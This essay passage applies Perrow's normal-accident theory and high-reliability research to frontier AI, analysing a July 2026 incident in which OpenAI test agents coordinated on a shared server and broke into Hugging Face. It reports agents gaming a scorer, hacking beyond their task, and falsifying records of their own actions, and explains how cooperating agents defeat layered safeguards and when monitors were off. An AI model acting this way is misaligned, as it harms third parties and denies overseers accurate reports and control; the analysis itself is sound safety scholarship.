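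Sammarco tried a more general method, on software. He had 32 volunteers operate two versions of a simulated office lighting system, one more complex than the other, and rate how predictable, observable and usable each was. In the first of three scenarios, the median predictability rating was 2.42 out of 5 for the complex version and 4.38 for the simpler one. He then compared the ratings with 15 measures taken from diagrams of the software. One of them, cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through a diagram as the number of arrows minus the number of points, plus two. Four points joined in a chain by three arrows score 1, and the same four points joined by seven arrows score 5. Five of the 15 measures tracked the volunteers' ratings, though an office lighting system is very different from a frontier model. They also covered only three of Perrow's marks, all of them marks of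 complexity, so the experiment doesn't measure coupling.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggested that someone might one day quantify theories like Perrow's for systems of many AIs. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* takes a step towards this with a graphical notation for how AI components, ordinary software and people connect. It assumes that systems with similar structures carry similar risks. An analyst could count paths in such a diagram, as Sammarco did, and write the values of S and R beside each connection. Testing whether the numbers predict accidents would be harder. Wolf could compare many refineries that do much the same work, but frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and, as Maas observed, they have reasons to keep the details of their incidents from one another.

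## Checking the score against the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

A well-documented accident can show whether the scores describe how trouble spreads in practice, though one accident cannot validate the scoring method. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The case involved many agents on shared machines, which is the version of "the system" that scored highest for complexity. The two detailed accounts of it are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the independent investigation with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

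### What the agents did

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards in its public products so that the test would measure the models' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other came from this group.

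Agents stuck on these tasks discovered that they could leave each other notes on a shared server that OpenAI provided for installing software. METR counted about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. Around 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. OpenAI states in its technical report that agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers, downloaded four private code repositories and reached a limited amount of internal data.

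The agents apparently attacked Hugging Face because they misunderstood how they would be scored. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had read the published paper on the test and concluded that a scorer would check how they got the answer, so they looked for ways to fool it. METR thinks they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI's post puts more weight on a search for solutions. METR's version explains more, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. OpenAI's scorer did not check how the agents got their answers, so they could have submitted them without the attack, which gained them nothing.

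METR's counts are more reliable than its account of motives. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI, could not question the main model, and relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the transcripts. OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information. The investigation did not cover how OpenAI's staff had responded, so the public relies on the company's account of that response. Perrow thought preventable accidents recur partly because those who investigate them often have a strong stake in the findings.

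### Four questions for classifying an accident

Perrow's definitions suggest a procedure. An analyst should first fix the boundary of the system and check that the damage went beyond a single part or unit. Four questions follow:

1. Which parts, procedures or people failed?
2. Had anyone foreseen that these failures could interact?
3. Could the staff understand what was happening in time to stop it?
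4. Was there slack that they could have used?

The break-in is a system accident if nobody foresaw the interaction or could understand it in time, and a component failure accident if designers had anticipated the sequence. It is a failure of management if people had a usable warning and time to act on it, even if the parts also interacted in surprising ways.

For the break-in, it makes sense to treat OpenAI's testing operation as the system, including the agents, the shared server, the monitoring tools and the staff. Hugging Face was outside that system, so it was a bystander, or what Perrow calls a third-party victim, though the accident injured nobody.

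Several things had gone wrong inside that boundary. The test contained impossible tasks that nobody had removed. The server software had flaws that its maker did not know about. OpenAI had monitors that check models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on these tests. The research model had trained during weeks when agents were already using an earlier message board, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced some complex forms of cheating. Hugging Face also had unknown flaws, and some of its users had left login credentials exposed online.

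Parts of the break-in were familiar, since researchers have known for at least a decade that models find unintended ways to earn a reward. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had recently documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. The surprise was that agents with separate tasks pooled their work. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), a post by a reliability engineer, attributes the accident more to behaviour no human would have expected than to a mistake by the agents.

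By July 8, however, some of OpenAI's own staff had already seen agents behave in this way. The company's two accounts record these warnings:

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders who handled the July response did not learn what this meant |
| June 27 | An alert led responders to agents using the shared server as a message board and as a route into the network | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
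| July 5 | The server had failed under the agents' traffic, and agents had taken administrator control of it | Staff took it offline and closed the gaps they knew of; tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19–20 | An alert showed unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Staff stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

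Three Mile Island had warnings too, and Perrow still called it a system accident because those warnings were a few reports among thousands. OpenAI's security staff presumably see many alerts as well. But the June warning came from the same test and the same server, eleven days before the new message board appeared, and the responders interpreted it correctly.

Nobody at OpenAI understood the whole affair in time. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. METR later used about $400,000 worth of AI analysis to reconstruct a single week. But staff didn't need to understand everything, because stopping the test was safe whether the agents were merely cheating or attacking another company. The crew at Three Mile Island had to choose between two actions, and either could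 do damage if they had misread the plant. A reactor also keeps producing heat after it shuts down, whereas a stopped agent does nothing further, though any programs it has left running elsewhere may continue.

The estimate of slack depends on which event we measure from. Agents set up the main message board at about 23:00 on July 8 and first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers at about 04:40 on July 11. Measured from the message board, S, the time between a bad change and harm that is hard to undo, was about 54 hours. R, the time people needed to notice and stop it, was more than ten days, so the coupling was tight by this comparison. But R was long mainly because the monitors were off. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, though this may be optimistic because the company improved its monitors with hindsight.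 OpenAI had already paused tests for a couple of days in early July, so it could have done so again.

Once the attack was under way, little slack remained. On July 11 the share of active agents taking part rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent within hours. The attack then faded, partly by luck. Around 01:30 on July 12 a large fraction of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped simultaneously, and METR suspects that an unrelated process killed them. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

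By these answers, the break-in was a failure of management. The first message board, in May, was closer to a system accident, because impossible tasks, a shared server and training in teamwork combined in a way that nobody seems to have planned for. The title of the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies Perrow's term to the whole affair, but the term is hard to justify for anything after June 27. "Component failure accident" fits even less well, because no designer had anticipated the sequence.

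### Where Perrow drew the line

Perrow used the term "system accident" more strictly than many of his admirers did. In March 2000 a reviewer of *Normal Accidents* wrote in *Technology Review* that Bhopal, Chernobyl, Challenger and the Exxon Valdez had borne out his warnings "perfectly". Perrow blamed all four on avoidable mistakes, and a year later he wrote that "none of these were truly system accidents."

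The loss of the space shuttle Challenger shows why he excluded such cases. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had found that the rubber seals in the rockets' joints eroded on earlier flights. The night before the January 1986 launch, they argued that the seals could fail in freezing weather, but managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight. People had foreseen the failure, understood it beforehand and had time to wait for a warmer day, so three of the four questions count against calling it a system accident.

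OpenAI's case is less clear. Its responders had noticed the agents' behaviour, but there is no sign that anyone predicted an attack on another company. In both cases, though, there was a warning about the actual hazard and a way to wait without losing much.

A company has some interest in the other verdict. Perrow developed his theory partly to defend operators whom investigators had blamed for accidents at a badly designed plant. When the plant's owner uses similar reasoning, it can excuse the people who made the decisions. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events," naming impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. This may be accurate, but OpenAI could have controlled two of these three factors and had already seen the third. To its credit, OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have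 led to an earlier response.

### Parts that look for gaps

Perrow's theory does not fit this accident well, whatever one concludes about management. In his account, system accidents are rare because small failures have to coincide by chance: "Everything must come together in just the right way." Unlike a stuck valve, an agent pursuing a result may test one safeguard after another and keep whatever works, so the weaknesses it combines do not coincide by chance.

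An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose there are three barriers, and any attempt has a 1 percent chance of getting past each one. An agent working alone gets past all three once in a million attempts on average. If 700 agents each make one attempt on their own, the chance that any of them succeeds is about 0.07 percent. Now suppose that when one agent gets past a barrier, it shows the others how. Each barrier then faces 700 attempts. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99^700, or about 99.9 percent, and the chance of getting past all three barriers is about 99.7 percent. Sharing therefore removes nearly all the added protection of having three barriers instead of one.

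The agents at OpenAI shared with each other, and Redwood Research and METR describe some that risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. The investigators concluded that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

The agents also interfered with the evidence. In about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR reviewed, agents had deliberately falsified some records of their own actions. These were small tests, and in the cases METR saw, the agents' stated aim was to deceive the automated scorer, not people. But Perrow's "indirect information" does not cover a component that tampers with instruments. It covers instruments that are incomplete or confusing, such as the poorly designed valve light that misled the crew at Three Mile Island.

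Adding backups is therefore an even weaker remedy than Perrow thought. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that Challenger's joints had a second seal as a backup, but the first seal's failure led the second to fail, and having a backup had made managers overconfident. Agents can create this kind of dependence even between safeguards that have no physical connection, by using what they learn at one on the next.

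A defender of Perrow could point out that plants have always contained people, who also pursue goals and work around rules. But the operators at Three Mile Island wanted the safeguards to work. A burglar is a closer comparison, and protecting against burglars is the job of security engineers, who assume that someone will look for the weakest point. Interactive complexity still describes part of the problem. OpenAI notes that agents can combine weaknesses into routes that "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately."

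Developers can also adjust an AI agent's goals, which a valve does not have. Some agents read the message board, called the activity unethical and refused to join. OpenAI later found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold when models ran with the instructions and software of its public product. Even after a drop that large, a few agents out of tens of thousands could still attack.

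### Alignment, security or drift

Many AI safety researchers consider the incident a crisis of alignment, meaning that developers cannot reliably make models pursue the intended aims. Their best evidence is that over 90 percent of the agents active on the message board during the attack joined in, even though they recognized that it was outside their task. These researchers think better containment only postpones the problem, because more capable agents will learn to hide their reasoning.

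Security specialists mostly blame the break-in on neglect of ordinary precautions. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, likewise calls it a systems problem more than an alignment problem. The shared server and the missing monitors support this view. But the agents also used previously unknown flaws. A company cannot repair a flaw it does not know about, so it can only limit what an intruder reaches afterwards.

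Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, take a position between the two. They think known methods of controlling agents would have prevented this incident, so OpenAI bears responsibility and the law should make companies liable for what their agents do. But they don't consider control a solved problem, because the methods have to improve as agents do. They would spend additional money on control before alignment. They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. If they are right about prevention, the break-in does not support Perrow's premise that organizations cannot eliminate such accidents, though their warning about future agents leaves open whether the premise is true.

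Another explanation for why the warnings seemed tolerable is normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept a breach of safety rules because it keeps happening without disaster. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, a September 2026 paper, borrows the concept from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of Challenger and names four causes: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, divisions within an organization that keep information from the people who need it, and overseers who lose their independence. Deviance can become normal without anyone being reckless. At NASA, each flight that survived damaged seals made the next launch easier to approve, until engineers had to prove that a launch was unsafe.

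OpenAI's warnings fit the third cause well, since one team had seen the message board in May but the leaders in July did not understand what it meant. The June decision to let the test continue looks like false assurance, but without knowing the reasons for it, nobody can tell whether staff had grown used to such behaviour or misjudged it. Two months is also a short time for a norm to drift. The paper cites the break-in only briefly, as a sign that the danger is no longer hypothetical, and does not trace OpenAI's decisions.

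The paper calls its reading of Three Mile Island complementary to Perrow's, but the two theories give different reasons for pessimism. Perrow argued that accidents would happen even in an organization that did everything right, while the paper argues that competitive pressure predisposes organizations to stop doing so. Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, adds that weak regulation and large rewards give AI companies little reason to accept delay. If that is correct, failures of management could be nearly as regular as system accidents. Showing this would require evidence from many organizations, and the paper concedes that its historical cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure.

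### Citing an incident as proof

Anyone who cites an AI incident as proof that accidents are inevitable has to show that a competent organization, using the means available, could not have prevented it. The July break-in does not meet this standard. It shows that safeguards can fail together and that a leading developer missed several chances to intervene. Supporters of a ban can fairly cite it as evidence of danger, since preventable accidents also count towards catastrophic potential, but they need other evidence that accidents are inevitable.

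The break-in also does little to confirm the high coupling score for groups of agents, because the failure of OpenAI's isolation was one of the reasons for that score. Leveson and colleagues quote a footnote in which Perrow recognizes this problem. He admits that he may have inferred a system's coupling from how often it had accidents, and says that a proper test would need systems he had not already examined. Leveson and colleagues add that risk depends on the design of a particular system, not on its industry. OpenAI has since removed the shared server from its research environment. If its researchers can work well without the server, that part of the coupling was a design choice.

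More incidents would help only if someone compared them properly. Millar lists several others from 2026, including Google's disclosure that its Gemini models had hacked three companies' systems in May. These incidents could mean that agents defeat good precautions, or that rival companies neglect the same precautions. Perrow complained that investigators blame whatever conditions they find after an accident and never examine the plants that had the same conditions and no accident. Examining the equivalent cases for AI would mean also studying test runs in which agents had impossible tasks and a way to communicate but stayed within the rules.

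The next incident at OpenAI may be more informative than this one. The company now requires monitoring of the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol that has tools during training or testing. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If agents broke into another company while staff were following those rules, that would support Perrow's claim about organizations much more strongly.

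## Asking whether a better organization could run it safely

OpenAI could have prevented the July break-in with precautions it already understood, so a more careful developer might avoid such accidents altogether. But Perrow's third premise is that no organization can eliminate them in a complex and tightly coupled technology. The main evidence against him comes from Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley. In the mid-1980s they began to study what they called high-reliability organizations, which run a hazardous technology for long periods with far fewer serious accidents than expected.

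### What the Berkeley researchers saw

Bourrier (2011) recounts in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* that the group first studied the American air traffic control system, the power operations of a Californian utility, and a naval group with two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. The group later added the utility's nuclear plant at Diablo Canyon. As a rough test, Roberts proposed counting the times an organization could have failed catastrophically but did not, and calling it highly reliable if the count ran to tens of thousands.

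Aircraft carriers were the most puzzling case. Utilities and air traffic control depend on long training, careful selection and stable teams, but a carrier has a young and largely inexperienced crew, replaces half its officers every year, and has to rebuild its working environment from scratch about every eighteen months. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1998) granted in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* that the idea of normal accidents seemed well grounded in both experience and theory. But the Navy performed very well, and they thought this strongly challenged what theorists believed about such organizations.

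They explained it by how the work was organized. Leaders and crew agreed that safety mattered as much as performance. Important jobs had backups. For example, at least three people, supervised by a senior officer, controlled the setting of the arresting gear (the cables that stop a landing aircraft). Crews trained constantly. The ship had a strict chain of command, but in an emergency authority moved to whoever knew most about the problem, and even the lowest-ranking sailor could call off a landing. If this works, it largely combines central orders with local judgement, which Perrow thought nearly impossible.

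Another condition was knowledge of the technology. La Porte and Consolini, in a 1991 article that Leveson and colleagues quote, describe people who "know almost everything technical about what they are doing" and still worry that they have missed something. A later list of the conditions, reproduced in the essay *High reliability organizations*, adds learning from accidents and near misses, and rehearsing failures through simulation. Bourrier adds that society has to demand that the organization never fail, and the organization has to answer to that demand, a condition that admirers of the theory often forget.

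The group chose its cases for their good records and never took a wider sample, which is an obvious weakness in these findings. Leveson and colleagues object that a good record does not prove that an organization's practices were responsible for it. Perrow suspected that the researchers had lost their objectivity by spending so long with their subjects. Bourrier's own fieldwork at four nuclear plants answers part of the first objection. She found that workers often departed informally from the rules at some plants but seldom at others, and she traced the difference to how each plant was organized. Organizations running broadly the same technology can therefore behave quite differently, though she was counting workarounds rather than accidents.

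### Nuclear weapons as a test

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, compared the two theories by studying the American nuclear arsenal. His publisher, Princeton University Press, says he worked from formerly classified archives. The arsenal was a hard case for Perrow because if good organization could make any dangerous system safe, it should have done so there. Craig explains in *Testing Organisation Man* that nobody wanted an accidental nuclear war, everyone would suffer from one, and the people in charge of the weapons were disciplined, intensively trained and cut off from civilian life.

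High-reliability theory predicted that the archives would contain few serious close calls, because backups and trained staff would catch trouble early. Perrow's theory predicted that strange combinations of small failures would keep getting past these safeguards, that backups would sometimes cause the trouble, and that fear of blame would hinder learning.

Sagan found many close calls, several of them from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. On October 25 a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a bear climbing the fence and mistook it for a person. Commanders had warned of Soviet saboteurs, so he fired and raised the alarm. At an air base in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm went off, signaling that war might have begun. Pilots ran to their aircraft, and an official had to drive onto the runway to stop them from taking off.

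Three days later, a radar station picked up a satellite near Cuba just as someone loaded a test tape simulating a Soviet attack. The operators thought the satellite was a missile heading for Florida, and the tape seemed to confirm it, so they reported an attack. Officers realized the mistake only after the expected explosion did not happen.

A third case involved a backup that the Air Force kept in place for years. It relied on a radar station at Thule, Greenland, to detect Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic, but harsh weather often cut off the station's communications. To avoid mistaking an outage for an attack, the Strategic Air Command kept a bomber armed with live hydrogen bombs nearby to check on the station. On January 21, 1968, according to MiGFlug's *Thule 1968* (2026), crew members had stowed three foam cushions on a hot-air outlet under a seat, and they pushed a fourth under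 the seat in flight. The resulting fire brought the aircraft down on the sea ice seven and a half miles from the base. The conventional explosives in all four bombs went off. There was no nuclear explosion, but plutonium contaminated the area, and the United States ended its airborne alert the next day, as *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* records.

If one of those bombs had produced a nuclear explosion close to the base, commanders in the United States would have lost contact with both the station and the aircraft that was supposed to tell them why the station had gone silent. This would have looked to them very much like the start of a Soviet attack.

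Yet the same arrangement had once worked as intended. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation describes an occasion when the Strategic Air Command's headquarters lost all its supposedly independent lines to the warning system at once, because they all passed through a single relay station in Colorado. Bomber crews across the country started their engines. Headquarters then reached the bomber near Thule by radio, and its crew contacted the warning station there and reported that no attack had taken place. A hidden common connection had defeated one backup, but another backup, which later became a hazard itself, caught the error.

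Sagan concluded that the near-accidents counted heavily against high-reliability theory. He thought much of the credit for avoiding disaster belonged to individual common sense, luck and people outside the organization. For instance, when an American spy plane strayed over Siberia during the missile crisis, Soviet fighter pilots held their fire. Craig agrees with Sagan, but also reports that bombers on alert after the crisis flew about 20 million miles without a reported accident, which a defender of the theory could cite as evidence.

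### Fewer accidents or none

La Porte denied that his group was competing with Perrow. Bourrier reports that in 1994 La Porte described the group's research as a follow-up to Perrow's, and that Perrow refused the connection. La Porte had a point, since some organizations can have far fewer accidents than expected even if none avoids them entirely. Rochlin came to regret the group's label, "high reliability," partly because it sounds like a standard someone has reached. He thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better.

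This truce works well for aircraft carriers but less well for nuclear weapons. A navy can lose an aircraft now and then and carry on, so it has every reason to adopt practices that make losses rarer. With nuclear weapons, the accidents that remain after everyone has done their best are what matter. Perrow's case for abandoning a technology requires only that some risk remains and that the worst accident is intolerable. High-reliability theorists can answer him by showing that good organization makes the remaining risk extremely small, which is a much stronger claim than that accidents are "far fewer than expected."

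Leveson and colleagues think both sides have confused reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, and a system is safe if it causes no unacceptable loss. A system can therefore be unsafe even when all its parts are reliable. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during descent, the legs produced a brief false signal, as engineers knew they would. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut off the engines, so the spacecraft crashed even though every part had worked. Leveson and colleagues add that nuclear plants of the Chernobyl design have a calculated average of 10,000 years between failures.

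The distinction between reliability and safety matters for AI agents. An agent that keeps trying until it gets a result is reliable in the engineer's sense, and developers have worked hard to make agents persistent. In July, that persistence was part of the hazard. A developer could double its checks that agents complete their tasks without improving safety.

Leveson and colleagues recommend that designers start with the losses they want to prevent, work out which conditions must never occur, and build the system and the organization to enforce those limits. This often removes the hazard instead of relying on people to be vigilant. They also explain why the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can safely have the authority to call off a landing, though not to order one. Designers and circumstances have provided a safe state to fall back on, because an aircraft that goes round again over an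 empty sea is nearly always safe. At a busy airport, the same decision has put aircraft in the path of others taking off from a crossing runway.

Their best example of success is SUBSAFE, a US Navy program that keeps submarine hulls watertight and makes sure a crew can recover from flooding. When they wrote in 2009, no submarine had been lost to hull failure in the 45 years since the program began. This counts against a strong reading of Perrow's third premise, because an organization seems to have eliminated one kind of disaster for decades. But SUBSAFE has a narrow aim that rarely conflicts with the submarine's mission, and the Navy has no competitors that could put it out of business. The lesson for an AI developer may be to pick one boundary, such as keeping test agents off the public internet, and enforce it without exceptions. That would be a much smaller achievement than running the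 whole technology safely.

### Why a clean record settles so little

No nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Leveson and colleagues cite this as evidence against Perrow, though they say the near misses Sagan documented can be read as proof of either luck or robust defences. Simple arithmetic shows why the record can't be used to settle which reading is right.

If the chance of an accidental detonation is 1 percent a year, and each year is independent, the chance of getting through 80 years without one is 0.99^80, or about 45 percent. If the yearly chance is only 0.1 percent, it is about 92 percent. Eighty years without a detonation therefore favour the lower estimate by roughly two to one, which is weak evidence. But over the next hundred years, the first estimate implies a 63 percent chance of at least one detonation, and the second about 10 percent. The record does rule out much higher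 rates, since at 5 percent a year the chance of 80 years without a detonation would be less than 2 percent.

Carrier landings are different because there are so many of them. If one landing in a thousand ended in disaster, a run of 10,000 without one would be nearly impossible. Roberts's test requires tens of thousands of opportunities to fail, and on that scale a good record is strong evidence of safety. There have been far fewer opportunities for nuclear war, and Craig observes that if the pessimists were proved right, there might be nobody left to record it.

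Counting near misses adds data but also another unknown, the chance that each one would have led to war. If each of twenty false alarms had a 5 percent chance of starting a war, the chance of getting through all twenty without one was about 36 percent, and we have been lucky. At 0.1 percent each, it was 98 percent, and the defences were sound. Sagan and his critics in effect disagree about the chance per alarm, which nobody can observe.

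The difficulty is worse for frontier AI in one respect. The nuclear arsenal changed slowly enough that experience from one decade was still partly useful to commanders in the next. A developer that has run its current model safely a million times has learned a lot about that model but less about its successor, which can do things the current one cannot. The developer therefore has to start counting safe runs again with each release.

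### Dietterich's proposal

The idea that AI developers should become high-reliability organizations goes back to at least 2018, when Dietterich argued in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that wherever an AI system's errors could be catastrophic, the system and the people around it must together meet that standard. He adopted five habits that Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999) had drawn from the Berkeley studies. Staff treat a period without failures as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough. They seek out competing explanations of anything unusual, and a small group always knows the current state of the system. Teams practise improvising together, and anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations.

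Dietterich also concluded that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot become highly reliable, which is closer to Perrow's position than it first appears. His example is face recognition. Over 15 public events, police in South Wales caught 234 people with outstanding warrants and had 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 percent of the alarms were wrong. Control-room staff can cope with that error rate if they check each alarm, but an officer with the same software in a body camera cannot when facing someone who may be armed. Dietterich would therefore keep the software in control rooms and give it up in body cameras.

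He also wanted AI systems to watch their human colleagues for overconfidence and complacency, and to have the power to stop work when they found either. This looks less attractive after July 2026, when agents falsified some records of their own actions. An AI monitor may share the flaws of the models it is meant to guard against, much as the Air Force's separate telephone lines shared a relay station.

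Dietterich was writing about organizations that use AI, but the same standard can be applied to the companies that build it, with the conditions from the Berkeley studies as a checklist. Most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, so this assessment may be too favorable or too harsh toward their rivals.

### Frontier developers against the conditions

The first condition is that everyone puts safety ahead of other goals. Leveson and colleagues point out that this was easy for the organizations in the Berkeley studies. Air traffic control exists to keep aircraft apart, and a carrier in peacetime can cancel flying in bad weather and lose very little. Most organizations exist for some purpose other than safety, and their staff notice what managers really want. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA gave shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds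 to the deadline for finishing the space station.

Frontier developers sell a product against rivals who are close behind. In an October 2026 opinion article, *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj calls the largest firms hostages of one another, because if one pushes ahead recklessly the others may feel compelled to follow. Anthropic tried to meet the condition anyway by promising to pause, much as a captain undertakes to stop flying when the weather turns, but in February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. A developer in its position can argue that stopping alone would only give the lead to someone less careful, and it may be right. But a developer that argues this concedes that competition keeps it from stopping, while the captain was free to stop.

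Rushing may also save less time than managers expect. Leveson and colleagues modelled NASA's program to return to the Moon and found that trying to speed up development made the design much less safe and shortened the schedule by less than 2 percent, because rushed work had to be redone. In the model, addressing safety early improved both schedule and budget. The model covered only one agency, and software is cheaper to redo than a spacecraft. Still, a developer that justifies cutting corners by pointing to competition should be able to show that doing so saves time.

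Redundancy is the next condition, and developers have plenty of it on paper. They filter training data, test models before release and run automated monitors on what the models do. Leveson and colleagues warn that backups protect against random part failures but do little against design errors. Three monitors built from one family of models may well make the same mistake at the same time, which is unlikely among three people checking the arresting gear on a carrier. A backup also works only if someone switches it on, and OpenAI had not switched on its reasoning monitors.

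Constant training and continuity of staff are harder to judge. Several people who worked on safety have left the leading companies. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left that company and called its culture "broken"; OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. These departures alone don't show that the companies can't be reliable, since the carriers lose half their officers every year and still operate reliably.

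Naval officers rotate on a schedule, and their successors take over a job that thousands have done before. The people who leave an AI company may still have been working out how to do their jobs, so more knowledge may leave with them. Officers also don't rotate out in protest. When AI staff resign because they think the company has its priorities wrong, that is also evidence against the first condition, although those who stay may disagree with them and have less reason to speak publicly.

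Developers could meet the condition about authority more easily than any other. Stopping a test is nearly always safe, like calling off a landing at sea. A company could adopt the carrier's rule by letting any employee halt any test or training run and letting nobody relax a safeguard without wider agreement. OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts moves in this direction. But the right to stop something does little good if people don't think they are expected to use it. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff understood the warning and still did not call for a halt. A widely used model is also more like the busy airport, because switching it off without warning may harm hospitals or banks that depend on it.

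Frontier developers fall furthest short on deep knowledge of the technology. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that the technology changes too quickly for a stable scientific consensus on how to manage its risks. Most standards for managing AI risk were written for systems that do one task. The practices emerging at frontier companies often fit poorly with established risk management and may undermine it. Some researchers are adapting methods from nuclear power and aviation, but the work is at an early stage. Whether the missing knowledge is itself a reason to stop is a separate argument.

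Stable technology allows deep knowledge, because people come to know a system thoroughly by running it for years. According to Leveson and colleagues, air traffic control had stayed essentially the same for thirty years, and aircraft carriers had seen only a few major changes in about seventy-five. They consider such stability impractical for companies that compete on innovation. For a frontier developer it is close to a contradiction, because a company that kept the same models for a decade could know them as well as the Navy knows its flight decks, but the models would no longer be frontier AI.

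The evidence on learning from incidents is mixed. OpenAI was as open after the break-in as one would expect a high-reliability organization to be, but its handling of the May warning fell short of that standard. Dietterich describes organizations that tell everyone about an anomaly in the hope that someone will recognize it.

Learning between companies is even harder. Bhardwaj recommends the nuclear industry's self-regulation as a model, because an accident at one plant damages the reputation of all of them. AI companies also have an interest in preventing each other's accidents, but they compete to have the most capable model, and a detailed account of how a model went wrong may reveal to rivals how it was built.

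The last condition is an outside demand for work without failures. Nuclear operators can lose their licence to run a plant, while developers in the United States need no licence to train a frontier model. Customers and investors mostly reward capability. Society doesn't yet demand the same reliability from these companies as it does from air traffic controllers, and by Bourrier's account an organization that doesn't face that demand cannot be a high-reliability organization in the original sense.

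### Why a willing company would still struggle

In 2023, AI safety researchers considered the case of a developer whose leaders sincerely wanted to change. They assumed the developer would follow a common plan, using each generation of models to help make the next one safe and checking before every step whether the next model is safe to run. The plan works only if the company can stop for as long as it takes when the next model isn't safe, and most of the difficulties the researchers foresaw concern stopping.

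Careful work is slow and irritating, so employees who do not believe in the danger will find ways around the precautions. Many have seen safety rules at other companies that protected nobody, and expect the same of these. The signs that it is time to stop may be subtle, and people are reluctant to notice them when a year's work is at stake. Once a project halts, hundreds of people have nothing to do, start to worry about their jobs, and press for a restart. Some will leave for a competitor and take what they know with them, which moves the dangerous work to a less careful company.

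Even where everyone agrees on the goal, organizations change slowly. Hospitals began to copy high-reliability organizations in the 2000s, after learning how many patients died of preventable errors. One American hospital group reported a large fall in serious safety events, but it took about eight years. Hospitals get clear feedback, and their staff want to prevent deaths. An AI company would have to make the same change faster, with less clear signs of failure and with staff who disagree about whether the danger is real.

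High-containment biology laboratories are a discouraging comparison, because people there reportedly cut corners even though everyone knows the material is deadly. People with experience of these laboratories describe staff who put off replacing the filters in their protective suits and worked through the night to finish experiments, and managers who argued for the lowest safety category they could get. These accounts are anecdotes, but they resemble the drift in safety standards at NASA before Challenger.

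Craig raises a related worry about the nuclear arsenal. The Strategic Air Command could attract able leaders and generous funds while war seemed close, but he expects standards to slip as the danger seems more remote. High reliability requires funding every year, even when the spending seems to have had no benefit.

Companies that design computer chips or self-driving cars offer a more hopeful comparison. Like AI developers, they create new and complicated products under commercial pressure, and one serious fault can ruin them. They often have more people verifying the product than designing it, and the verifiers succeed by finding faults. They also release the product in stages, at first perhaps only in certain places and weather. This approach may suit AI developers better than that of an aircraft carrier, because it does not depend on a stable technology. But a chip company that fails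 loses its own money, whereas an AI accident could harm bystanders who had no say in how large the verification team should be.

### Where the failure lies

OpenAI, as the operator, was responsible for much of what went wrong there. Any frontier developer could already run monitors on every test, make sure people use their right to stop work, and share warnings between teams. As long as companies neglect these measures, we can learn little from their accidents about what a good organization could achieve.

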